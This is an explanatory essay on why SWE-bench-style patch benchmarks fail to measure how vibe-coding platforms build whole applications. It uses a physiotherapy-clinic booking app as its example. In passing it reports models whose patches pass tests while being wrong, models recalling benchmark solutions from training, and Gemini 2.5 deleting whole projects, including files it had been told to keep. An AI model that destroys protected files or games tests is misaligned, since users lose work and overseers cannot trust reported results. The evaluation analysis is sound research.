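# Why code-patch benchmarks such as SWE-bench do not measure how well vibe-coding platforms build whole applications

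## What does a vibe-coding platform have to do to turn a description into an application?

In vibe coding, a person describes the program they want in ordinary language, an AI writes the code, and the person judges the result by trying it out, largely without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed without looking at it, pasting in error messages with no comment, and working as if he could "forget that the code even exists". He had in mind small, throwaway weekend projects.

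People soon stretched the term to cover almost any programming with AI help. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues for keeping it narrow. It uses a separate name, agentic programming, for what many professionals now do, which is to let AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, also found the definition unsettled and studied only the "pure" kind, in which the user never sees the code. The pure kind is the one that matters for commercial products, since many of their customers could not review the code.

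Vibe-coding platforms are hosted services that turn a plain-language description into a running application. Lovable, Replit, Bolt and v0 are among the best known. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on it describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry. They make websites, internal tools, customer databases, inventory systems and online shops. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, a news report on the same figures, noted that nobody had audited them, and most numbers about the industry deserve the same caution. Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, counted 1.2 million new projects a week, but she runs growth at the company, and the count includes projects that were started but never finished. Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, reported a claim by Lovable's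 co-founder Fabian Hedin that two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use the product, often because staff found it for themselves. Even if these figures are much too high, people use the platform for far more than weekend projects.

Users' own skills affect the applications they get. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 students build small web applications by prompting alone, and a human grader scored the results. The scores correlated with the students' achievement in computer science (0.39) and, less strongly, with their writing skill (0.29). These findings may not apply to clinic owners or shopkeepers, or to larger applications. But if knowledge of computing helps even when nobody looks at the code, a platform for people without that knowledge has to supply it.

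### Model, agent, harness, platform

The AI in a vibe-coding platform has several layers built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, including code. On its own, the model can write a booking page, but it cannot run the page, detect a crash, or store bookings.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, an editor and a browser to read and change files, run the program and examine the result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, runs the loop and checks the result. Lovable's *The model picker is a dead end* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Add payments to my app". The agent has to work out what the user meant, find the relevant parts of the project, plan the change, write it, run the application and see whether it works. If something breaks, the harness determines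 the next step, which may be a retry, a new plan, a different tool or model, or a question to the user.

Adjusting the harness can be as simple as changing the model's instructions. In one internal test, Lovable's engineers saw a model reread files already in its context and check them again after successful edits. They kept the model and told it to trust the edit result and skip the extra calls. The company also uses different models for different parts of a single build, including some it trained itself.

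A vibe-coding platform supplies everything an application needs to run outside the conversation. Cloudflare's *AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a guide for companies that want to build one, lists four components: access to models, a secure place to run the generated code, a way to deploy and host very large numbers of applications, and monitoring. A coding assistant for programmers can leave out most of this because it works in an existing codebase that already has a database and hosting, and a person can read its changes and reject them.

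### A brief, and the parts of the application behind it

A brief is the plain-language description that the user gives the platform. The following one is an invented illustration:

> We run a physiotherapy clinic. Patients should be able to book and cancel appointments online and pay a deposit by card. Therapists can read notes only on their own patients. The manager sets our opening hours and can issue refunds. Patients get an email reminder before each appointment.

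That description takes a minute to write, but the web application needed to fulfill it has many parts, most of which the clinic's owner would never name.

The front end is what people see, including the calendar, the booking form and the therapist's list of notes. It runs in the visitor's browser. The back end runs on a server and applies the rules, such as preventing bookings outside opening hours. It reads from and writes to a database, which keeps lasting records in tables, with one for patients, for example, and another for appointments. Sign-in, or authentication, establishes who a visitor is, and roles determine what that visitor may see and do. The clinic has three roles (patient, therapist and manager), so this is a multi-role application.

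The application also relies on outside services to process card payments and email the reminders. It identifies itself to each service with a secret key, which works like a password. The reminders also need a scheduled job, code that runs automatically at set times. Finally, the application needs hosting, which means keeping it running on computers that the public can reach at a web address. An application's deployment configuration consists of the settings, keys, database setup and hosting instructions it needs to run for real users.

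### From the brief to a published application

This section uses Lovable as the main example because its documentation is unusually detailed. Other platforms differ in specifics, but all have to do roughly the same work.

The platform first has to interpret the description. In *Vibe Coding*, Bamil (2025) proposed a general design for such systems in which the first component sorts the user's text into functions, style and constraints, and resolves anything unclear by asking the user or adopting a reasonable default. For example, "their own patients" could mean the patients the manager has assigned to a therapist, everyone that therapist has ever treated, or only people with an upcoming appointment. The owner knows which, but has probably never put it into words. If the platform picks a meaning without asking, the owner may never learn that there was a choice.

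The platform can then plan the application before building it, if the user wants. In Lovable's Plan mode, the agent inspects the project, often asks clarifying questions, and writes an editable plan that covers its assumptions, data models and order of work. It changes no code until the user approves the plan. Replit's Plan Mode also separates questions and planning from changes to code or data. Lovable's default mode writes code, however, so an owner can skip planning. For the clinic, somebody has to decide what happens to the deposit when a patient cancels an hour before the appointment. The manager "can issue refunds", which might mean that the manager approves every refund, or that most are automatic and the manager handles the exceptions.

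The platform next designs how the data is organized, which is the hardest thing to change later. Lovable creates the tables from the user's description, and by default its agent can change the database's structure and the sign-in settings without approval. The brief doesn't specify whether each note should be tied to the therapist who wrote it or to the patient. If Lovable ties notes to the therapist, a colleague who takes over the patient opens an empty file. If it ties them to the patient, the colleague sees the whole history, including things the patient may have told only the first therapist.

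The platform also chooses where the data is stored. When Lovable enables the back end automatically, it uses the region nearest the user unless the user or the workspace has set another one, and nobody can move the project to a different region afterwards. An owner who wrote the brief while travelling could end up with patient records stored on the wrong continent.

Then the agent writes the code. Lovable's Build mode edits the front end, back end and configuration together, and can work on a single message for up to ten hours, though most finish much sooner. The platform chooses the technology in advance. According to Real Python's *Lovable*, projects use the React library and the TypeScript language on a standard template, with a back end derived from the open-source database service Supabase.

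Generated code needs somewhere to run while it is still unfinished, and nobody has checked whether it is safe. Singh, Kankani and Kozlov, in *Deploy your own AI vibe coding platform*, describe how this works in VibeSDK, an open-source platform from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare:

1. The platform gives each user a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the code can do anything a normal development machine allows but cannot touch other users' systems.
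2. The model's files go into the sandbox, often as changes to a ready-made template for a common type of application.
3. The platform installs the software packages that the code relies on and starts a server.
4. It opens a temporary web address, the preview, where the user can click through the running application.
5. It collects error messages and logs and feeds them back to the model, which attempts a repair.

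The last step explains much of why these products feel effortless, but it can miss faults that, unlike crashes, produce no error message, such as letting a therapist see too many notes. At this stage, the agent must also decide where to enforce the rule about notes. It can have the front end hide other therapists' patients, or it can have the back end and database refuse to send those notes. The two look identical on screen, but only the second stops somebody who skips the page and sends a request directly to the server.

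The owner has to do some of the work of connecting outside services. Lovable has built-in payments through Stripe or Paddle, and in autumn 2026 it added a PayPal connection that can take booking deposits and issue refunds. But the clinic must open the payment account itself, and it needs its own internet domain to send emails from the application. The agent writes the code that connects the application to these services, and has to decide how long to hold a slot while a patient types in a card number. Two patients can pay for the same half-hour if there is no hold, while a single abandoned payment blocks the slot permanently if the hold never expires.

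Some testing happens automatically, and some only when the user asks. When a user adds or changes a rule, such as a price, a limit or a permission, Lovable writes a small test for it and runs the tests that cover the change before reporting the work as done. In applications created since May 2026, it also does this for rules on the server, except in edge functions, which are separate server programs that get tests only on request. Lovable's agent can also operate the application in a browser, signing in and filling out forms. It may do this on its own when investigating a problem, but otherwise does so only when the user asks. Replit's *App Testing* describes a similar agent that clicks through the application like a user and repairs the faults it finds.

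To test the clinic application's privacy rule, the platform has to decide which accounts to use. A therapist can open their own notes whether or not the rule works, so the platform needs to sign in as a second therapist and check that the first one's notes won't open. But an agent that has misread "their own patients" will probably write a test based on the same misreading, and the test will pass.

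Publishing takes two clicks. Lovable takes a snapshot of the project and puts it at a public address with an encrypted connection. The live version stays the same while the user continues editing. Singh and colleagues report that VibeSDK packages the contents of the sandbox, moves them to a second sandbox used only for deployment, and sends the application from there to Cloudflare's network, where it runs isolated from other applications. Publishing also involves deciding who may visit. By default, Lovable lets anyone with the link open the published application. That is right for a booking page, but it means that only sign-in and the database's access rules keep the notes private.

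Lovable automatically checks those access rules when the user opens the publishing dialog. If it finds critical problems, it shows a warning and a button to publish anyway, unless an administrator has blocked publishing in such cases. An owner who cannot read code has to judge whether a finding about "row-level security" (the database rules that determine which records each person may read) is serious. The application also needs attention after publication, because its back end uses paid credits as it runs. If the credits run out, the back end can pause, leaving the clinic with a web page that cannot take bookings.

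Suppose the clinic later opens a second site and the owner wants patients to be able to choose between them. The agent now has to change an existing program. Of all the steps, this is the most like the task in code-patch benchmarks such as SWE-bench, except that the program has live data behind it. Lovable lets the user try the change in a draft with its own back end and example records. When the user accepts the draft, changes to the database's structure and the back-end functions reach the live application at once, but the new pages do not appear until the user publishes again. Until then, the old pages run on the changed database, and Lovable advises publishing straight away.

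The agent must also decide which site to assign to the several hundred appointments that patients made before there was a second site. It has to leave everything else unchanged. *Vibe Coding* warns that a request for one improvement can easily introduce errors in unrelated code. On a long project, the agent may also be working from a summary of the earlier conversation. If it settled the meaning of "their own patients" by default in the first week and nobody wrote that down, it may choose a different meaning now that some therapists work at both sites.

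## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and how well?

SWE-bench measures whether an AI can change an existing program to fix a reported problem. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code and discuss it in public. A user who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then writes edits to fix it and submits them as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who control the official version of the code, review the edits and merge them if they approve. In each SWE-bench task, an AI has to write the edits for an issue that was already fixed this way.

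### From a GitHub issue to a score

The benchmark's builders pick an issue that maintainers have already resolved and restore the codebase to its state just before the fix. They also prepare a self-contained environment with the software versions that the program and its tests need to run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the AI receives the issue text and the old codebase, and must write a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it.

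Those tests come from the project itself. Programmers who fix a bug usually add small test programs that run the affected code and compare the result with the right answer. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old codebase and passes after the human fix, so it shows whether a patch has fixed the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the human fix, so it shows whether a patch has broken something else. A patch solves the task only if it passes every test of both types. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves, so 60% on a set of 500 means it solved 300.

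Suppose an open-source calendar program has this invented issue: "My monthly event on the 31st stops after January. It should keep repeating." The maintainers decided that in a shorter month the event should fall on the last day. They added two tests with their fix, one checking that the event appears on 28 February and the other that it appears again on 31 March. Forty older tests, for things like weekly events and time zones, pass before and after. Five agents submit patches:

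| What the patch does | Fail-to-pass tests | Pass-to-pass tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the event to the last day of any shorter month | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | Solved |
| Moves the event to 28 February and leaves it on the 28th from then on | 1 of 2 | 40 of 40 | Not solved |
| Moves the event correctly but breaks one kind of weekly event | 2 of 2 | 39 of 40 | Not solved |
| Skips February and resumes on 31 March | 1 of 2 | 40 of 40 | Not solved |
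| Handles February only, so the event stops in April | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | Solved |

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so the patch that breaks a weekly event fails even though it passes 41 of 42 tests. A patch that skips February also fails, although skipping it is a reasonable reading of the issue, which never mentioned the last day of the month. The patch that handles only February is wrong, but it counts as solved because no test covers April.

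Even so, the design was a big improvement on older coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, which consisted of short, self-contained exercises. SWE-bench uses problems that real users had in programs that people depend on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the setup realistic because the model gets what a maintainer would see. A computer grades each patch by running tests, so nobody has to read it. Any laboratory can also run next year's model on the same tasks and compare it with this year's.

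### Three versions and their scores

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. It contains 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, *UTBoost*, 2025). Some tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to a task. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of a Verified score depends on one project, Django, a framework for building websites. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 tasks from Django, 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, and only one from Flask, another web framework.

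SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has larger tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, with human fixes that change 107 lines across four files on average. Experts rewrite each issue into a problem statement and a list of requirements. The 731 public tasks span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Another 276 tasks use the private code of startups, and Scale keeps the remaining 858 unpublished. A small revision in February 2026 removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025, according to the project's code page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

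R&D World (2026) compiled scores from the developers' own documents in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro and had no Verified score. Both companies have released newer models since.

Verified is close to saturation, when the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. The half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is two or three tasks out of 500. Pro has also approached saturation surprisingly fast. When Scale published its first results, the best model solved 23.3% of the public set, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score rose to 80.3% in eight months.

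### Tests that reject good patches and accept bad ones

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. They selected 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of those tasks.

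The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required an incidental detail of the human fix. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the task description left out. For example, one SymPy fix resolved three issues, and the tests check all three, but the task description includes only one.

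These percentages apply only to tasks that a model had struggled with, which OpenAI chose because they were more likely to be faulty. Even if the other 362 tasks have no faults, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. This makes the latest scores hard to interpret. Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. Newer models may have become good at guessing what a maintainer would name a function, and they may also have seen the answers.

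Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, wrong patches that pass the tests. In June 2025 they had a language model write extra tests for each task, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on both the human fix and the AI patches that had passed the original tests. Two of the researchers examined every case where the results differed. One task, from the charting library seaborn, requires a function that handles missing data in either of two inputs. The original test removes data from both inputs. An AI patch passed that test but crashed when only one input had missing data.

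"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. In the 26 tasks in Verified, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. The scoring program also often misread the test logs. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, and changed 18 rankings on Lite and 11 on Verified. The weak tests affected only about 5% of Verified, so they could not have inflated any score by more than about five points, but that is enough to reorder agents whose scores are a point or two apart.

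Extra tests catch only the mistakes they were written to look for. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that compared the behavior of AI patches with that of the human fixes. Of the patches counted as solutions, 7.8% failed tests the developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. Different behavior isn't always wrong, as the calendar that skips February shows, so the 29.6% is not an error rate.

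SWE-bench Pro also has many broken tasks. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it advised other developers to use Pro instead, then audited Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

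Some of Pro's broken tasks are too easy to pass and others are too hard. The agent review judged the tests too weak in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the human reviewers did so in 9.4%. The other broken tasks, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark, have tests that are too strict, or descriptions that are misleading or omit something the tests require. An agent that did exactly what each task asked, and passed none of these tasks by luck, would score around 75%, but the top score in June was already 80.3%.

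### Answers that the models had already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's problems or solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its issues, fixes and related discussions have been public for years, and developers train models on public code.

To check whether models had been trained on the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django task from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and quoted a code comment there word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix of a third task, including the line numbers. OpenAI reports this for "certain tasks" and gives no overall share, so nobody can calculate how much it affects a score. OpenAI also found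 that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, because training had given them details that the description left out.

It can be hard to tell whether a model remembers the answer to a task or only the project it comes from. In one Django task, the tests require a setting named `edit_only` that is not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the release notes of a later Django version. A programmer who knew Django well might have recalled it too, but this knowledge would not help with a program that was not in the model's training data.

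Gorinova and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the original SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that the issue text gave away the solution for about a third of the patches that passed. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who found that models identified the files to edit in a way that suggested they had memorized material from the projects.

Pro is better protected against contamination. Scale took its public tasks from projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination when it tested models on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Scores on the private set offer another check, since its code has never been public. In Scale's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public set to 17.8% on the private one, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Memory of the public projects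 could explain these drops, but so could harder code in the private ones.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) has the same ambiguity. Its benchmark uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best entry, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may simply be harder than Pro's.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

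Even a perfect set of tests shows only that a program behaves correctly in the situations tested. Maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether they would accept it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks on GitHub, much as they would review any pull request, without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

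The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers are evidently inconsistent, or their standards have changed. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem at all, problems the tests had missed.

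The reasons maintainers rejected patches also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches they accepted hardly changed, but on many tasks the patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. The SWE-bench score alone would have shown clear progress. The change from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a pull request after review, and that better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they normally rely on. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI. The human fixes in the sample were small, at about 17 changed lines, so the study provides little evidence about patches the size of Pro's. METR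 found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and the newest model it tested was more than a year old by December 2026.

Results from real projects are similar. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues of 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to 61,000 projects. The projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent. These rates reflect maintainers' actual decisions, but they aren't a direct check on SWE-bench, because maintainers reject pull requests for many reasons, including that nobody wanted the change.

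### Benchmarks that grade more than the tests

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn maintainers' judgment into a test that a computer can apply at scale. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published it in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects built 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed "blockers", the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and lesser points of quality. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

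FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check whether a patch works. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and confirm that any tests the agent wrote fail on the old, faulty code. A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards, and another adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch isn't rejected over the name of a function. Each task's author must also try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that is very different from the official one. By Cognition's own measurement, FrontierCode accepts wrong patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

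In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One task shows how strict the grading can be. It asks the model to write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output on screen is identical, but if somebody later changed the new function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Other maintainers might have accepted it, and METR's 68% suggests that human programmers would not get full marks under such a standard either.

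Another benchmark, *Senior SWE-Bench* from the data company Snorkel AI, gives a "basic" rate for patches that work and a "tasteful" rate for those that also follow the practices of the codebase. Ehrenberg (2026) published both rates in July in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*. The table lists them beside the scores that R&D World and Lu and colleagues reported for the same two models.

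| Benchmark | What counts | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the hidden tests | 88.6% | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Pro | Passing the hidden tests | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Working correctly | 39.8% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | Working correctly and fitting the codebase | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | Weighted quality score, zero if a blocker fails | 13.4% | 6.3% |

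The tasks differ, so the drop from 88.6% to 13.4% reflects both harder problems and stricter grading. The two Senior SWE-Bench rows are easier to compare because they cover the same tasks. GPT-5.5 leads by 17 points when a patch only has to work, but trails by nine when it also has to fit the existing codebase.

Models have improved quickly on FrontierCode too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers, and Cognition checked the official solutions so closely that 80% of them now differ from the code the projects merged. On the previous version, 1.1, the eight models in Cognition's comparison scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, they range from 17.7% for Kimi K3 to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

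Cognition guards against contamination by keeping its tasks private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives zero to any run that looked up a solution online. Outsiders can't check private tasks, whereas researchers could find so many faults in Verified and Pro because those tasks were public. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. He wants each one to publish the results of audits, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. A benchmark with private tasks could publish most of that, but readers couldn't check it against the tasks.

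### The harness behind the number

A SWE-bench score usually appears next to a model's name, but it also depends on the harness. Gorinova and colleagues cite results from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 79.8% in ForgeCode. On SWE-bench Verified, they cite differences of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between standard and customized harnesses. These gaps are as large as those between successive generations of models.

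A model's score also depends on its budget. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on Pro in Scale's first results and 41.8%, at a high reasoning setting, on Scale's current leaderboard. Scale limited some of its runs to 50 turns and a fixed cost, and allowed 250 turns with no cost limit in the others. Some of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months may therefore have come from more generous conditions rather than better models.

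Some evaluators, such as the Center for AI Safety, deal with this by running every model in the same way. Epoch AI overhauled its harness for Verified in February 2026 and had to retest key models, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. A common harness makes comparisons fairer, but it may suit some models better than others. Gorinova and colleagues cite research by Fan and colleagues in which the same harness used its token budget three to seven times more effectively with some models than with others. Vibe-coding platforms run many of these models in their own harnesses, with different instructions, tools and spending limits from those used to produce the published scores.

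## Why might a good patch score not carry over to a whole application?

The case against judging vibe-coding platforms by patch scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a patch task, other people have settled most of the requirements, the architecture, the running environment and the rules about users before the agent starts.
2. The worth of an application built from a brief depends heavily on those decisions.
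3. Skill at patching does not guarantee skill at making them.
4. Therefore, a patch score is not enough to judge how well an AI builds applications.

This conclusion would hold even if patching code and building applications were closely related abilities. They probably are related, since both require an agent to read code, trace an error to its cause and write something that runs. An agent that can't stop a monthly event from vanishing in February, for example, probably won't write a reliable booking calendar. A very low patch score is therefore a bad sign, but a high one doesn't show how the agent would handle decisions that the patch tasks didn't require.

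### What is settled before a patch task begins

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by trying to remove the unclear issues from SWE-bench, all of which maintainers had already resolved. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks they examined as underspecified. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the examined tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and a serious objection from one of a task's three reviewers was enough to exclude it. This made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed many of the tasks in which an agent would have had to work out what somebody wanted.

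SWE-bench Pro specifies even more in advance. Scale Labs bases its lists of requirements on the tests and, where necessary, gives the agent the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. Scale says the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a repair from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. OpenAI's audits found that plenty of ambiguity remained in both benchmarks, but an agent gets no credit for handling it sensibly. It has to guess what the maintainers chose because it can't ask anyone.

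The table compares a typical patch task with the brief for the physiotherapy clinic's booking system.

| Decision | Who decides in a patch task | Who decides for the clinic | Could a patch test detect a bad choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "their own patients" means | Maintainers, through the issue and the tests | The owner, if the platform asks; otherwise the agent | Only if the test's author has already picked a meaning |
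| Language, framework and type of database | The project's founders, years earlier | Mostly the platform, through its template | Rarely, since a poor choice can still give the right output |
| Whether a note belongs to a patient or a therapist | Usually the existing database design | The agent | Only if a test moves a patient to a new therapist |
| Where to enforce the privacy rule | Usually the existing permission code | The agent | Yes, if a test requests another therapist's notes directly from the server |
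| How long to hold a slot during payment | Maintainers, if the program takes bookings | The agent | Yes, if a test has two patients paying at once |
| Secret keys, hosting and data region | The benchmark's builders, for the test machine only | The platform and the owner | No, because the tests never leave the prepared environment |
| What must stay the same after a change | Maintainers, through the older tests | The agent and the owner | Yes, wherever an older test exists |

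Automated tests could catch several of these mistakes, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a mistake. Nobody has done this for a new application, whereas the maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench did it years ago.

Conventional tests are also hard to apply to whole applications, because they call parts of a program by name, and an agent that starts from scratch chooses its own names. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes how the evaluation company Vals AI ran into this problem while designing a benchmark of whole web applications. Vals could have put the names in the brief, but ordinary users don't write briefs that way, so it decided to have a browser agent operate the finished application instead.

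However, Vals made some of the architectural decisions in advance. It gave every model a database with sign-in and services for payments and email, and told them all to use the same web framework. Commercial platforms make similar choices in their templates, so their agents don't start from nothing either. Building an application therefore differs least from patching in the choice of technology, and most in working out what the client wants, how to organize the data and who may see it.

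### How much depends on those decisions

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProgramBench* that early choices about language, data structures and organization shape a codebase "far more profoundly than any individual code change". Krishnan saw this when models picked libraries or a folder structure that caused errors later in the build. The better models recovered, but weaker ones either let the errors accumulate until they gave up or kept starting again. Gemini 2.5 sometimes deleted the whole project, including files it had been told to keep.

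The argument is much stronger for applications like the clinic's, which depend more on these decisions, than for the weekend projects that Karpathy had in mind. The clinic's application has three kinds of user, holds medical notes and takes card payments, and the owner would not see some of the worst faults it could have. A personal habit tracker has one user and little sensitive data, so almost any sensible default will do.

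ProgramBench offers some evidence on whether patching skill carries over to design. The agent receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can choose any language and structure, because the hidden tests check only behavior. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The models also tended to put all their code in a few long files, where human programmers had divided it into many.

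In one variation of the experiment, Yang and colleagues banned the language of the original program, expecting this to make the tasks harder. Two Claude models did get worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. When free to choose, the GPT models had evidently picked a less suitable language, and that design decision had made their programs worse than they could have been.

The very low scores have other causes too. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests, and an agent fails the task if it fails a single test. The developers have also released stronger models since May. But ProgramBench is easier than building from a brief in one respect, because an agent that is unsure what the program should do can run the original. The clinic's owner has no finished booking system for the agent to consult.

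Other benchmarks also suggest that skill at one coding task doesn't automatically transfer to another. *BeyondSWE* has 500 tasks in four settings, including generating a whole codebase, and no model performed consistently across the four settings. In *ViBench*, a benchmark of vibe coding, models with freely downloadable weights struggled to build applications even though they were competitive on SWE-bench.

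### Covering too little, or measuring the wrong thing

Researchers who study tests would call this a problem of construct validity. The idea comes from psychology, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench compares well on this last point, since its issues come from real projects. But its scores are much better evidence that a system can fix reported problems in Python projects than that it can build what a client needs.

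*Unified validity and threats*, a chapter on educational measurement, names two ways a test can fall short, underrepresentation and misrepresentation. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park covers too little because it leaves out traffic. One with instructions in a language the learner barely reads partly measures reading, so some good drivers will fail it.

A patch score covers too little to judge application building, because the agent doesn't have to interview a client, design a database from scratch or put anything online. It also measures some of the wrong things, such as whether a model remembers Django's release notes or can guess that a maintainer named a function `get_annotation`. Better tests and uncontaminated tasks would fix the second problem but not the first, so even a flawless SWE-bench would give little evidence of whether a platform can build an application that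 follows the clinic's privacy rule.

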